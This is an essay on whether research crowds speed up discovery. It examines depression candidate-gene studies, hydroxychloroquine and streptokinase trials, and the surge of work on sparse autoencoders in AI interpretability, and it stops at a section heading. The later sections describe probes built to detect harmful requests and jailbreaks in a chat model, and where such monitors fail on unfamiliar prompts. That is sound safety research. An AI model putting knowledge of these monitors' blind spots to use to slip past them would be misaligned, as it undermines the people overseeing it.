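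A deeper problem is that citations measure attention. People cite a paper because it is right, because it is wrong, because a reviewer expects to see it, or to show which debate they are joining. Peer review has its own biases, such as favoring famous universities, but reviewers are at least supposed to judge whether the work is good. One of the most-cited papers in psychiatric genetics shows how poorly citations can reflect whether a finding is true.

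### Depression genes: 25 years of small studies

A candidate gene is a gene researchers choose in advance because its biology suggests a link to an illness. For depression, the favourite candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of this gene. By July 2018 the paper had more than 8,000 citations.

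Research on the genetics of depression was already crowded by 2013. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a search that year for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups agreed with each other. Researchers studied 18 genes at least ten times each between 1991 and 2016.

Most of these studies were too small to answer the question. When geneticists later searched the whole genome, the strongest single variant they found changed the odds of depression by about 4%. Detecting an effect that small 80% of the time takes about 34,100 people, half of them with depression. In 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345. A study of that size would detect the 4% effect about 6% of the time, while a gene with no effect would still give a significant result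 5% of the time. So by Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds that the gene has such an effect by only about 1.2. A negative result multiplies them by 0.99, so even 60 negative results would leave the odds at more than half their original value.

Even so, 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results. Results were significant in 96% of first reports of an effect and 27% of replication attempts. Selective publication probably explains much of the gap. Researchers could also try several measures of depression and several kinds of stress until they found a significant result.

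Pooling the studies didn't fix this, because any selection that biased the studies also biases the pooled result. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists pooled results for 26 genes. Seven were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

Geneticists finally ran a large enough test in 2019, with samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Most of the data came from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers, and from an international psychiatric consortium. The team registered its plan in advance, then checked 16 of the best-known variants against eight measures of depression and five measures of adversity. The test included five of the seven genes that had passed in the pooled results, and none passed again. No variant made people detectably more vulnerable to trauma or poverty. One variant affected current symptoms, but by less than 2% per copy. As a set, the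 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

Defenders of candidate genes had long complained that big studies measure depression crudely. The 2019 team simulated that problem and found that they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find, even with half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports assigned at random. In the same data, they easily detected that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression by about 65%.

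The first researchers made reasonable guesses about which genes to study, since cheap genome-wide tests didn't exist in the 1990s. But when the simple associations failed to replicate, researchers turned to interactions with stress, or to other variants in the same genes. Each step was plausible because biology is complicated, but together they meant that no failure ever counted against the gene. The crowd had a quarter of a century to find the mistake, but the correction came from people with a different method and a much larger shared dataset.

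### Hydroxychloroquine: an answer within months, from two trials

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that looked promising against the COVID-19 virus in laboratory tests. Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, found almost 700 trials of treatments and preventives in the pandemic's first 100 days, with a median target of about 120 participants. Around one in five tested hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine. Counts of hydroxychloroquine trials vary with what they include. *Open science saves lives* gives 218 registered by 26 April 2020. Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, counted only randomised trials of treatment and found 192 registered by the end of 2021.

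In that second count, 44% of the trials that gave an enrollment target aimed for 100 patients or fewer. More than a third of the 192 trials ended early, were suspended or never started, and 70% had no public results by October 2022.

Two large trials settled whether hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients. The British-led RECOVERY trial compared 1,561 patients on the drug with 3,155 on usual care, and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY trial had 1,853 patients in all. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. By then, both trials had stopped giving the drug to new patients, and an early analysis of RECOVERY had found no reduction in deaths.

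Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, show how little the rest of the trials added. They asked the investigators of 83 trials for unpublished data and pooled 26 trials of hydroxychloroquine with 10,012 patients. The odds of dying were 11% higher with the drug, with a plausible range from 2% to 20%. RECOVERY and SOLIDARITY supplied about two-thirds of the patients. RECOVERY alone supplied more than three-quarters of the deaths, and the precision of such a comparison depends mainly on the number of deaths. Twelve of the trials recorded none. In the trials that used lower doses, which exclude both large ones, the odds of dying with the drug could have been anywhere from 27% lower to 30% higher, so a doctor who had seen only those results would not have known whether to prescribe it.

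The parallel-attempts model favours many attempts when they differ and any one of them can succeed. Most of these trials addressed the same question and were too small to answer it. They could have been useful together. Eighty trials of 60 patients each, with one protocol and a promise to share the data, would have had 4,800 patients, slightly more than RECOVERY's comparison. Instead, many of them competed for patients. Janiaud and colleagues found that 169 smaller trials were testing the same treatments as 11 trials with over 5,000 participants each. Of the 28 trials that Axfors and colleagues included, counting those of chloroquine, only two had reached their target size.

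Faster publication didn't help much either. *Why is it important to implement meta-research in universities and institutes* cites a comparison in which journals took a median of 13 days to accept COVID-19 papers, compared with 110 for earlier research, and the COVID-19 papers scored lower on quality. *The Rise and Fall of Hydroxychloroquine* describes reports from single hospitals that contradicted each other through the spring. In May, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, then retracted it because nobody could substantiate the data.

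More recent papers disagree about whether the duplication was avoidable. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* attributes it to a "hype train phenomenon" and a lack of coordinating institutions. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* describes duplication and redundancy as unavoidable, though it also attributes how little many trials achieved to poor design and coordination. Some duplication was surely unavoidable, because nobody knew in March 2020 which trials would manage to recruit patients. But RECOVERY enrolled thousands of patients in the same months, so hospitals could join a large trial where one was available.

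Small trials also do badly without a surge. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* found at least one form of waste, meaning failings in individual trials rather than duplication, in 127 of 164 trials. The wasteful trials were more often small and run at a single centre. The pandemic may mostly have led to more trials of a kind that medicine was already producing.

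### Clot-dissolving drugs: did 34,542 patients enrol too late?

Researchers in the crowded field of heart attack treatment were right that streptokinase works, but critics say they kept testing it long after they should have known. The drug dissolves the blood clots that cause most heart attacks, and researchers ran 33 trials of it between 1959 and 1988.

Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, pooled the trials in order of date, recalculating the result after each one. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the drug had significantly reduced deaths, with the odds of death 26% lower than in the comparison groups. Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and barely changed that estimate. Most of those patients were in two trials, the Italian GISSI trial, with 11,712, and ISIS-2, with 17,187.

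The delay also affected patients outside the trials. Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, note that the pooled benefit was highly significant by 1977, but guidance for doctors didn't widely recommend the treatment until ten years later, after the two huge trials. When the GISSI investigators planned their trial, they assumed that 10% of untreated patients would die and that the drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths. On those figures, the drug would have prevented two deaths among every hundred patients who went without it.

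Teachers used this for years as the textbook case of waste, but Boesen and Gluud (2024) argue in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* that this reading is mistaken, partly because of repeated testing. If a drug does nothing and someone checks the running total after each of ten equally large trials, the chance that at least one check looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 19%. Calling the result conclusive as early as 1973 therefore requires a stricter standard than Lau and colleagues used.

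Using a stricter standard that also allows for differences between the trials, Boesen and Gluud found that the evidence became conclusive in 1985, with the German-led ISAM trial. GISSI had started in 1984, and ISIS-2 started before ISAM's results were published. An earlier reanalysis, from 1997, found that the evidence became conclusive while GISSI was under way.

Boesen and Gluud also argue that nobody should have pooled the early trials at all. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, others with glucose or with heparin, which also acts on clotting. The larger ones counted deaths over periods ranging from three weeks to six months. Several were not blinded, and it was unclear how some had assigned patients to groups. Before GISSI and ISIS-2, only ISAM was large, blinded and placebo-controlled. Boesen and Gluud conclude that GISSI and ISIS-2, both huge trials, were justified. They did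 not register their own analysis in advance, and they say that other reasonable choices might have given different dates.

They seem right that 1973 is too early, but that only changes which patients' participation was wasted. If a dozen or more trials over 25 years produced evidence too poor to combine, those trials taught doctors little, and one decent trial of a few thousand people in the 1960s could have spared most of their patients. The ISIS-2 investigators wrote in a 1985 review that the drug's benefit was highly significant and that no plausible bias could explain it. They still ran their trial, partly because so few doctors then trusted a pooled result.

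### Why one crowd took months and the others decades

Statistical power made the biggest difference. Very large studies settled the questions about depression genes and hydroxychloroquine, and made the rest of the literature nearly irrelevant. Streptokinase is a partial exception because its small trials pointed to the correct answer, but they didn't persuade doctors, and a careful reader had reasons to doubt them. More studies help only if each is informative or somebody can combine them.

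Hydroxychloroquine trials also had an unambiguous outcome to measure, which was whether a patient was alive after a month. Roughly a quarter of RECOVERY's patients died, so the data accumulated quickly. Depression and stress each have many definitions, which left room to explain away any failure. But researchers still have to agree to measure even an obvious outcome. In the first 100 days of the pandemic, 53% of the trials that Janiaud and colleagues examined didn't list death as an outcome.

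Publishing failures mattered most for the genes, because the studies were small and readers judged the idea by how many had succeeded. It mattered less for hydroxychloroquine. Axfors and colleagues obtained data from 12 unpublished trials, which leaned slightly toward a benefit (odds of death 8% lower, with very wide uncertainty), but the big trials outweighed them. With streptokinase, researchers published plenty of results, but nobody combined them until the 1980s.

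The remaining factor is coordination, which made the large studies possible. RECOVERY, GISSI and UK Biobank each brought many hospitals or volunteers into one shared project, where each participating doctor would otherwise have run a small study or none. The evidence supports this version of critical mass quite well, but it requires people to pool their effort on a common measurement, which hundreds of teams working separately don't do. Luck and urgency also played a part, since few diseases produce thousands of severely ill patients in a single spring and governments rarely want an answer so badly.

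Some researchers keep studying a question even after it has a clear answer. Fincham and colleagues found eight hydroxychloroquine trials registered after February 2021. By then a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, had concluded that the drug has little or no effect on deaths and that nobody should start more trials. Research on depression genes has continued for longer. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) was still collecting such studies three years after the large test. A more recent review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, gathers studies of whether particular genes change the effect of exercise on depression, though it warns that a large and dependable effect from any single variant is statistically unlikely. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive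 disorder* (2021) found no link between the six genes and depression in patients in north-western Pakistan, but recommended studying the same genes in more detail.

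## What did the surge of work on sparse autoencoders produce?

Around 2022, researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped to explain language models by working out what each neuron does, but many neurons seemed to do several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the most popular solution proposed, and work on them has since become the alignment field's best-documented research surge.

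### How the method works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each neuron supplies one number in a list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text, so a researcher who sees it activate learns very little about what the model is processing.

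The usual explanation is superposition. A model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is stored as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Citations raise only the first neuron, dialogue raises only the second, and Korean text raises both in the ratio 3 to 4. Either neuron alone is ambiguous. An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It has a dictionary of items called latents, usually many more than there are neurons, and each latent has its own pattern. The encoder computes a value for every latent by taking a weighted sum of the neurons, adding an offset and replacing negative results with zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's pattern by its value and adds up the results, which should give back the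 original activity. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the neurons' activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and the f's are the latents' values. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Every pattern has length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by using small values and long patterns.

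Now suppose the two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and λ = 1. The SAE can reconstruct these perfectly as 3 of citations plus 4 of dialogue, for a loss of 7, or as 5 of Korean text, whose pattern is (0.6, 0.8), for a loss of 5. Training therefore favours the explanation with one active latent. If the text was dialogue full of citations, that explanation is wrong, so the method depends on the assumption that few concepts are active at a time.

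Lowering the Korean latent from 5 to 4.5 reduces the loss to 4.75, because it adds 0.25 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.5. The SAE therefore gives active latents values that are too low. Researchers call this shrinkage, and much of the later work went into removing it.

Latents come out of training without labels, so a researcher has to read passages where a latent is active and guess what they share, or have another language model guess. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each latent, then use the description to predict where the latent would be active in new text. The latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many latents remained obscure. On average, though,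 latents scored well above neurons and features found by older methods, except in later layers, where the advantage shrank to almost nothing. Some latents were very easy to interpret, such as one that was active only on apostrophes. Removing it made the model less likely to write "s" next.

### From two papers to a crowd

The basic method predates its use on language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, cites work from 2011 that found features such as edges in images. In alignment, work on SAEs began with an interim report from the company Conjecture in December 2022. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report and published in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed on 4 October with an SAE that split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents.

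Both papers studied small models, and in 2024 three large companies tried the method on big ones. In May, Anthropic published results from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of up to 34 million latents. It also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because staff had turned up the latent for it. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind released hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models that summer.

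The GPT-4 result also showed how much these dictionaries missed. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a measure that earlier papers had used.

Two sources help to date the surge. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists posts with that tag on a forum where many alignment researchers publish. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys research papers and preprints. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and a database of language-processing papers for sparse autoencoders, dictionary learning and related terms, up to 12 October 2026, and kept 138 of 194 candidates.

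| Year | Forum posts, January–June | Forum posts, July–December | Studies in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| 2024 | 39 | 61 | 18 |
| 2025 | 29 | 12 | 53 |
| 2026 | 9 (to April) | – | 66 (to 12 October) |

The survey doesn't cover every paper, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against using it to measure growth. They concentrated on 2024 onward and counted a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 as a 2025 paper, so the survey overstates how far the papers lag the posts. It also can't be split reliably into half-years. The forum's tag is applied loosely too, covering beginners' guides, links to papers and one post arguing that language models probably aren't conscious.

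Still, the two columns differ too much for that to be the full explanation. Forum posts peaked at 38 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 23, 17 and 12 in the next three quarters. Most of that fall came before Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in late March 2025, that it was giving SAEs lower priority. Meanwhile the academic literature kept growing. At the rate so far, 2026 would end with about 85 papers, 60% more than 2025. But submissions to ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rose by 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525. By that rough comparison, SAE papers were growing only about as fast as machine learning in general by 2026. The surge in alignment lasted from about late 2023 to early 2025, and the work since then looks more like research on an ordinary academic topic.

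Most of the academic papers aren't mainly about alignment, either. Of the 138 in the survey, 17 have safety or alignment as their main topic. The largest groups are 33 studies of latents and how to interpret them, and 28 on dictionary design. The survey deals with language processing, so it probably misses some safety work, but counting all 138 as alignment research would exaggerate the surge considerably.

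### What drew people in

The timing suggests that the companies were the main cause of the surge. The number of posts rose from 4 in the first half of 2023 to 39 in the first half of 2024. The Anthropic paper came out between those two periods, and the busiest quarter came right after the Claude and GPT-4 results. Companies also provided most of the jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated in April that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on Anthropic's own team, which had hired ten people in 2023. Students who wanted one of those jobs could see what the employers were publishing.

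Getting started with SAEs also took little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by the standards of the time, and released their code. By November 2023 the forum had exercises that beginners could run in a web browser, and in August 2024 somebody posted instructions for training an SAE in under half an hour on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A small SAE could therefore be a weekend project, but large ones needed much more computing power.

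In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, interpretability researcher agarriga attributes much of the topic's popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and to the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. This is one person's impression, and agarriga admits to not having followed the peak as it happened, but other evidence fits it. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Nanda, counts him among the top few people who helped the field grow from a handful to potentially hundreds in about five years. The website version of *Sparse Coding*, the entry on this agenda in Arb Research's 2025 review, lists 43 outputs, and Nanda is an author of 12.

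MATS, the training program described earlier, has a better claim than most to early involvement, because the Cunningham paper lists it among its authors' affiliations. This suggests that MATS supported an early project, but not that it drew many researchers to the topic. The Cunningham paper followed up Conjecture's report, and Anthropic reached the same method independently. Without MATS, Anthropic's October paper would almost certainly still have appeared and generated most of the excitement.

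The program and its mentors plausibly turned that excitement into finished papers by people who would otherwise have lacked supervision or computing time. There is no good way to tell how many of them would have worked on SAEs anyway, because nobody seems to have followed the applicants whom mentors turned down. Nanda's 12 papers are an awkward measure, since some come from his own staff rather than from trainees. Funders' calls look even less important, as Open Philanthropy's call for proposals dates from 2025, when interest on the forum was already declining. Steering programs didn't start this surge, but they probably made it larger and more concentrated around a few mentors.

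### What everyone could use

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of a shared resource from the surge. They built it so that outside researchers would not have to train their own SAEs. It covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third, with more than 400 SAEs in the main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required saving about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of model activity to disk.

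No university group or trainee would do that for one paper. If a hundred projects use the result, each project's share of the training compute is about 0.2% of what it took to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than generating them again.

This is the economy of scale that defenders of critical mass have in mind. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that many studies that edit a model's behaviour or build a system start from an existing dictionary. Google has since released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

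But Gemma Scope had ten authors, so it resembles the earlier case of a few engineers providing what small groups lack. The many other researchers working on sparse autoencoders were the reason to build it, but they did not do the work of building it.

Smaller groups and individuals built much of the rest. Open training code and ready-made dictionaries appeared on the forum in December 2023, followed in February 2024 by SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, an old public model. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a latent and the text that activates it, came out in March, as did a library for making similar displays. In June, OpenAI released its code, its own GPT-2 dictionaries and a viewer for the GPT-4 latents. These tools overlapped somewhat, but they were useful within weeks, and a newcomer in mid-2024 could start by investigating a question about a latent instead of spending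 a month on engineering.

Researchers also shared small results about training. Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra training signal to revive latents that have stopped activating. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried it and reported in April 2024 that it did worse than the older remedy of resetting those latents. After a modification the two performed about equally, so the team kept the older one. Anthropic wrote in the same month that it had stopped using either, because under 1% of its latents now died. DeepMind's replication probably saved several other teams a week each.

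### Which variants fixed something?

By mid-2024 researchers were proposing new versions of the SAE every few weeks. Most of them changed the rule that determines which latents are active.

| Variant | What it changes | Fault it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One part of the encoder selects latents and another sets their values; the penalty applies only to selection | Shrinkage |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each input and drops the penalty | Shrinkage; hard-to-control sparsity |
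| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own threshold and penalises the number of active latents | None that Gated had left |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so that complicated inputs can use more | TopK's fixed number per input |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves | Narrow latents displacing general ones |

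*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, showed that gated SAEs corrected shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be systematically too small. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for similar accuracy. Unlike most such papers, the paper tested whether the latents had become easier to understand. Raters scored 342 latents 0, 1 or 2, mostly without knowing which type of SAE each came from. The gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, a difference that might be chance, so the test did not clearly show an improvement. The raters were the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they were unlikely to be biased against the method.

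TopK also removed shrinkage, but more simply, and it let researchers set the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues then addressed a worse problem, the death of latents during training. Without intervention, up to 90% of the latents in their large dictionaries died. In Anthropic's dictionary, only 12 million of the 34 million were alive. Two changes to the training procedure cut the dead share to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary. This was arguably a bigger contribution than TopK, since a dead latent wastes computing power and represents nothing.

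JumpReLU is harder to defend as a separate advance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that a gated SAE with shared weights is already mathematically a JumpReLU SAE. JumpReLU trains the thresholds more cleanly, but Lieberum and colleagues, who adopted it for Gemma Scope, call it only a slight improvement in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. BatchTopK is also hard to defend as a separate advance, because it removes a restriction that TopK introduced and JumpReLU never had. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it reconstructs better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU on one Gemma model were mixed.

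Matryoshka SAEs address a fault called absorption, which better reconstruction doesn't fix. For example, a dictionary may have one latent for words that begin with S and another for "snake". The SAE can then save on sparsity by using only the "snake" latent when that word appears, so the general latent doesn't activate on some of the words it supposedly detects. Absorption matters more for safety than a few points of accuracy, because a latent for deception with unpredictable gaps would be a poor way to detect it.

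Many papers tried to improve the trade-off because it was easy to measure. Gao and colleagues, who improved it themselves, explained that it can't be the goal because an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent and would reveal nothing. Researchers needed other tests, and in December 2024 a group of them released SAEBench, which combines several. Some check whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept, and others check whether one can edit a concept without disturbing related ones. Researchers could then compare variants on the same tests for the first time.

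The tests turned out to be less reliable than their users assumed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures and concluded that two were unfit for use. At some settings, scores on those two fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better. Chanin then trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores could be used to tell the versions apart with any confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored highest in each of the three repeats.

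Researchers who compared similar SAEs on one run each may therefore have been reporting differences due to chance. This casts doubt on many smaller improvements, but the fixes for shrinkage and dead latents still stand because their effects were large and researchers could measure them directly. The audit also counts in favour of shared tools. Chanin could do it because the benchmark, the Gemma Scope dictionaries and the code were all public, though it came seventeen months after SAEBench, by which time many people had relied on the scores.

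### Were the papers redundant?

The 43 outputs in *Sparse Coding* give an idea of what researchers were doing by 2025. In a rough sort by title, 15 use SAEs or close relatives to study particular models and abilities, including vision models and reasoning models. Eleven propose new variants or replacements, and 10 examine how well SAEs work or how to measure that. Five try to put SAEs to practical use, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and two offer tools or better ways to label latents.

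The forty papers on the list vary. Nearly a quarter of them scrutinize the method, a healthier share than in the depression-gene literature for most of its history. But the papers are more alike than their titles suggest. Those that trained an SAE on yet another kind of model and found readable latents probably added little by 2025.

The two founding papers are the obvious pair to test for redundancy, because they appeared less than three weeks apart, used nearly the same loss and reached the same main conclusion, that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. The second paper's main result was already available, so the paper was redundant unless it also provided a useful check.

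Bricken and colleagues came to the method separately from Cunningham and colleagues, and credited the earlier paper as independent work. They trained their own one-layer model, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used public models with several layers. They also studied neurons inside the layer, while the first paper dealt mainly with the stream of activity that passes between layers. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed that one of their design choices hurt performance on the neurons inside the layer, so the second paper tested the idea where the first was weaker. The second paper also relied much more on close inspection of individual latents than on automatic scores. If the first result had been an accident of one model or one scoring method, the second paper would have had a good chance of exposing it.

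The Anthropic paper also reported a negative result. The team had first tried to build models whose neurons wouldn't mix concepts, by forcing very few to be active at once. The neurons still mixed concepts, which gave anyone else planning this approach a reason to reconsider. A small example shows why the mixing persisted. Suppose one on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If it is active for only one word, the model's average error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it is active for two, the error is about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron.

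So the second paper was a good replication. Both teams asked whether latents make sense to a reader, and their agreement is evidence that latents are readable. But neither team compared SAEs with a simpler method on a practical task, so the second paper adds little evidence about whether SAEs are useful.

That pair is an easy case because it predates the surge. Gated and TopK SAEs are a harder case, since the papers appeared six weeks apart in the spring of 2024 and both fixed shrinkage. In the TopK paper, Gao and colleagues found the two methods about equally good at trading sparsity against reconstruction, although TopK did better on a test of how well the language model still predicts text. TopK was therefore largely redundant as a fix for shrinkage, but the paper also contributed work on dead latents and very large dictionaries, and its comparison independently confirmed that gating improves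 on the original design.

The closest overlap came in December 2024, when two posts introducing Matryoshka SAEs appeared on the forum five days apart. If the groups had known of each other sooner, one of them could have spent the autumn on something else. They wrote the idea up in a single paper, which came out in 2025. Noa Nabeshima, who had written the first post, was among its authors, along with Bart Bussmann, Adam Karvonen and Nanda.

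## How was the disappointing result on sparse autoencoders found, and did the crowd speed it up?

By September 2024, researchers had plenty of evidence that people can read SAE latents, but little evidence that this is useful. To test whether it is, they needed a downstream task, meaning a practical task that can be described without mentioning SAEs, and a baseline, meaning a simpler method that SAEs must outperform to be worth using. Over the next six months, several groups published such comparisons, and SAEs did worse than the baseline in most of them.

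### Spotting harmful requests

The best-known test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built the Gemma Scope dictionaries. In late March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one labelled property. It multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with the values of a few latents.

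The team expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the model's activity, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of these patterns.

Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to trick a model into complying, but the test used different ones. Both also included prompts that look harmful but aren't. In training, for example, a user might ask how many words a dangerous request contains, while in the test a user might ask for the request to be repeated in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words or familiar jailbreaks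 would do badly on the test.

The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single latent couldn't separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training set. About 20 latents could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind. But on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected the latents to do better, they did clearly worse than the linear probe.

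Some of the shortfall arose because Google had trained these dictionaries on ordinary text, without any of the chat model's own replies. When the team trained them further on conversations, the gap shrank by about half. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, which let the probe use all the latents. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activity, so it put about 5% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.1%. Further training the dictionaries on conversations only reduced the difference to 0.039. The reconstruction lacked some of the information about harmful intent, so a better choice of latents could not have closed the whole gap.

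SAEs did help clean the data. A latent for question marks separated the two classes well, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

This was one test of one concept, and the team wrote that it would not have changed direction on this result alone. The team also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should perform best in such a comparison, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. But other groups had found similar results on other tasks.

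### 113 datasets and four handicaps

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had run a much broader test, with 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. In one, the probe had to say whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether a named athlete played basketball. Kantamneni and colleagues expected ordinary probes to win when data was plentiful and clean, so they also created four conditions meant to favour SAEs:

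- very few training examples, in some cases only two
- lopsided classes, with as few as 5% of the examples in one of them
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

For the first two conditions, they imagined someone who already has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data, a set of examples kept aside for this choice. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. The difference in test score shows how much SAE probes add for someone who already has decent methods, which is a fairer measure than how well the probes do on their own.

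The gain from adding SAE probes was about zero. With plentiful data, choosing probes by validation score selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly, presumably because some of those probes had scored well on the validation data by chance. With few examples or imbalanced classes, SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve results. Validation scores can't be trusted when labels are wrong or the test data differs from the training data, so for those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average. The main results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with another group's SAEs.

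In one failure, a latent that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent represented an English phrase rather than the more general concept its label suggested.

Kantamneni and colleagues also explained why Anthropic researchers had found, in October 2024, that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. The Anthropic method took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the end of the prompt. With the Anthropic method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes an effective way to use the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had applied its method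 to both kinds of probe, but taking the highest value works poorly on the raw activity that ordinary probes use, so the comparison put them at a disadvantage.

The most favourable result for sparse autoencoders came from a grammar dataset. A latent for ungrammatical text seemed to conflict with many of the labels, and a vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of their labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, but the researchers could also have found the errors with the ordinary probe.

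Finally, they compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from Anthropic's original to Matryoshka. Later designs did slightly better on this task on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Steering and unlearning

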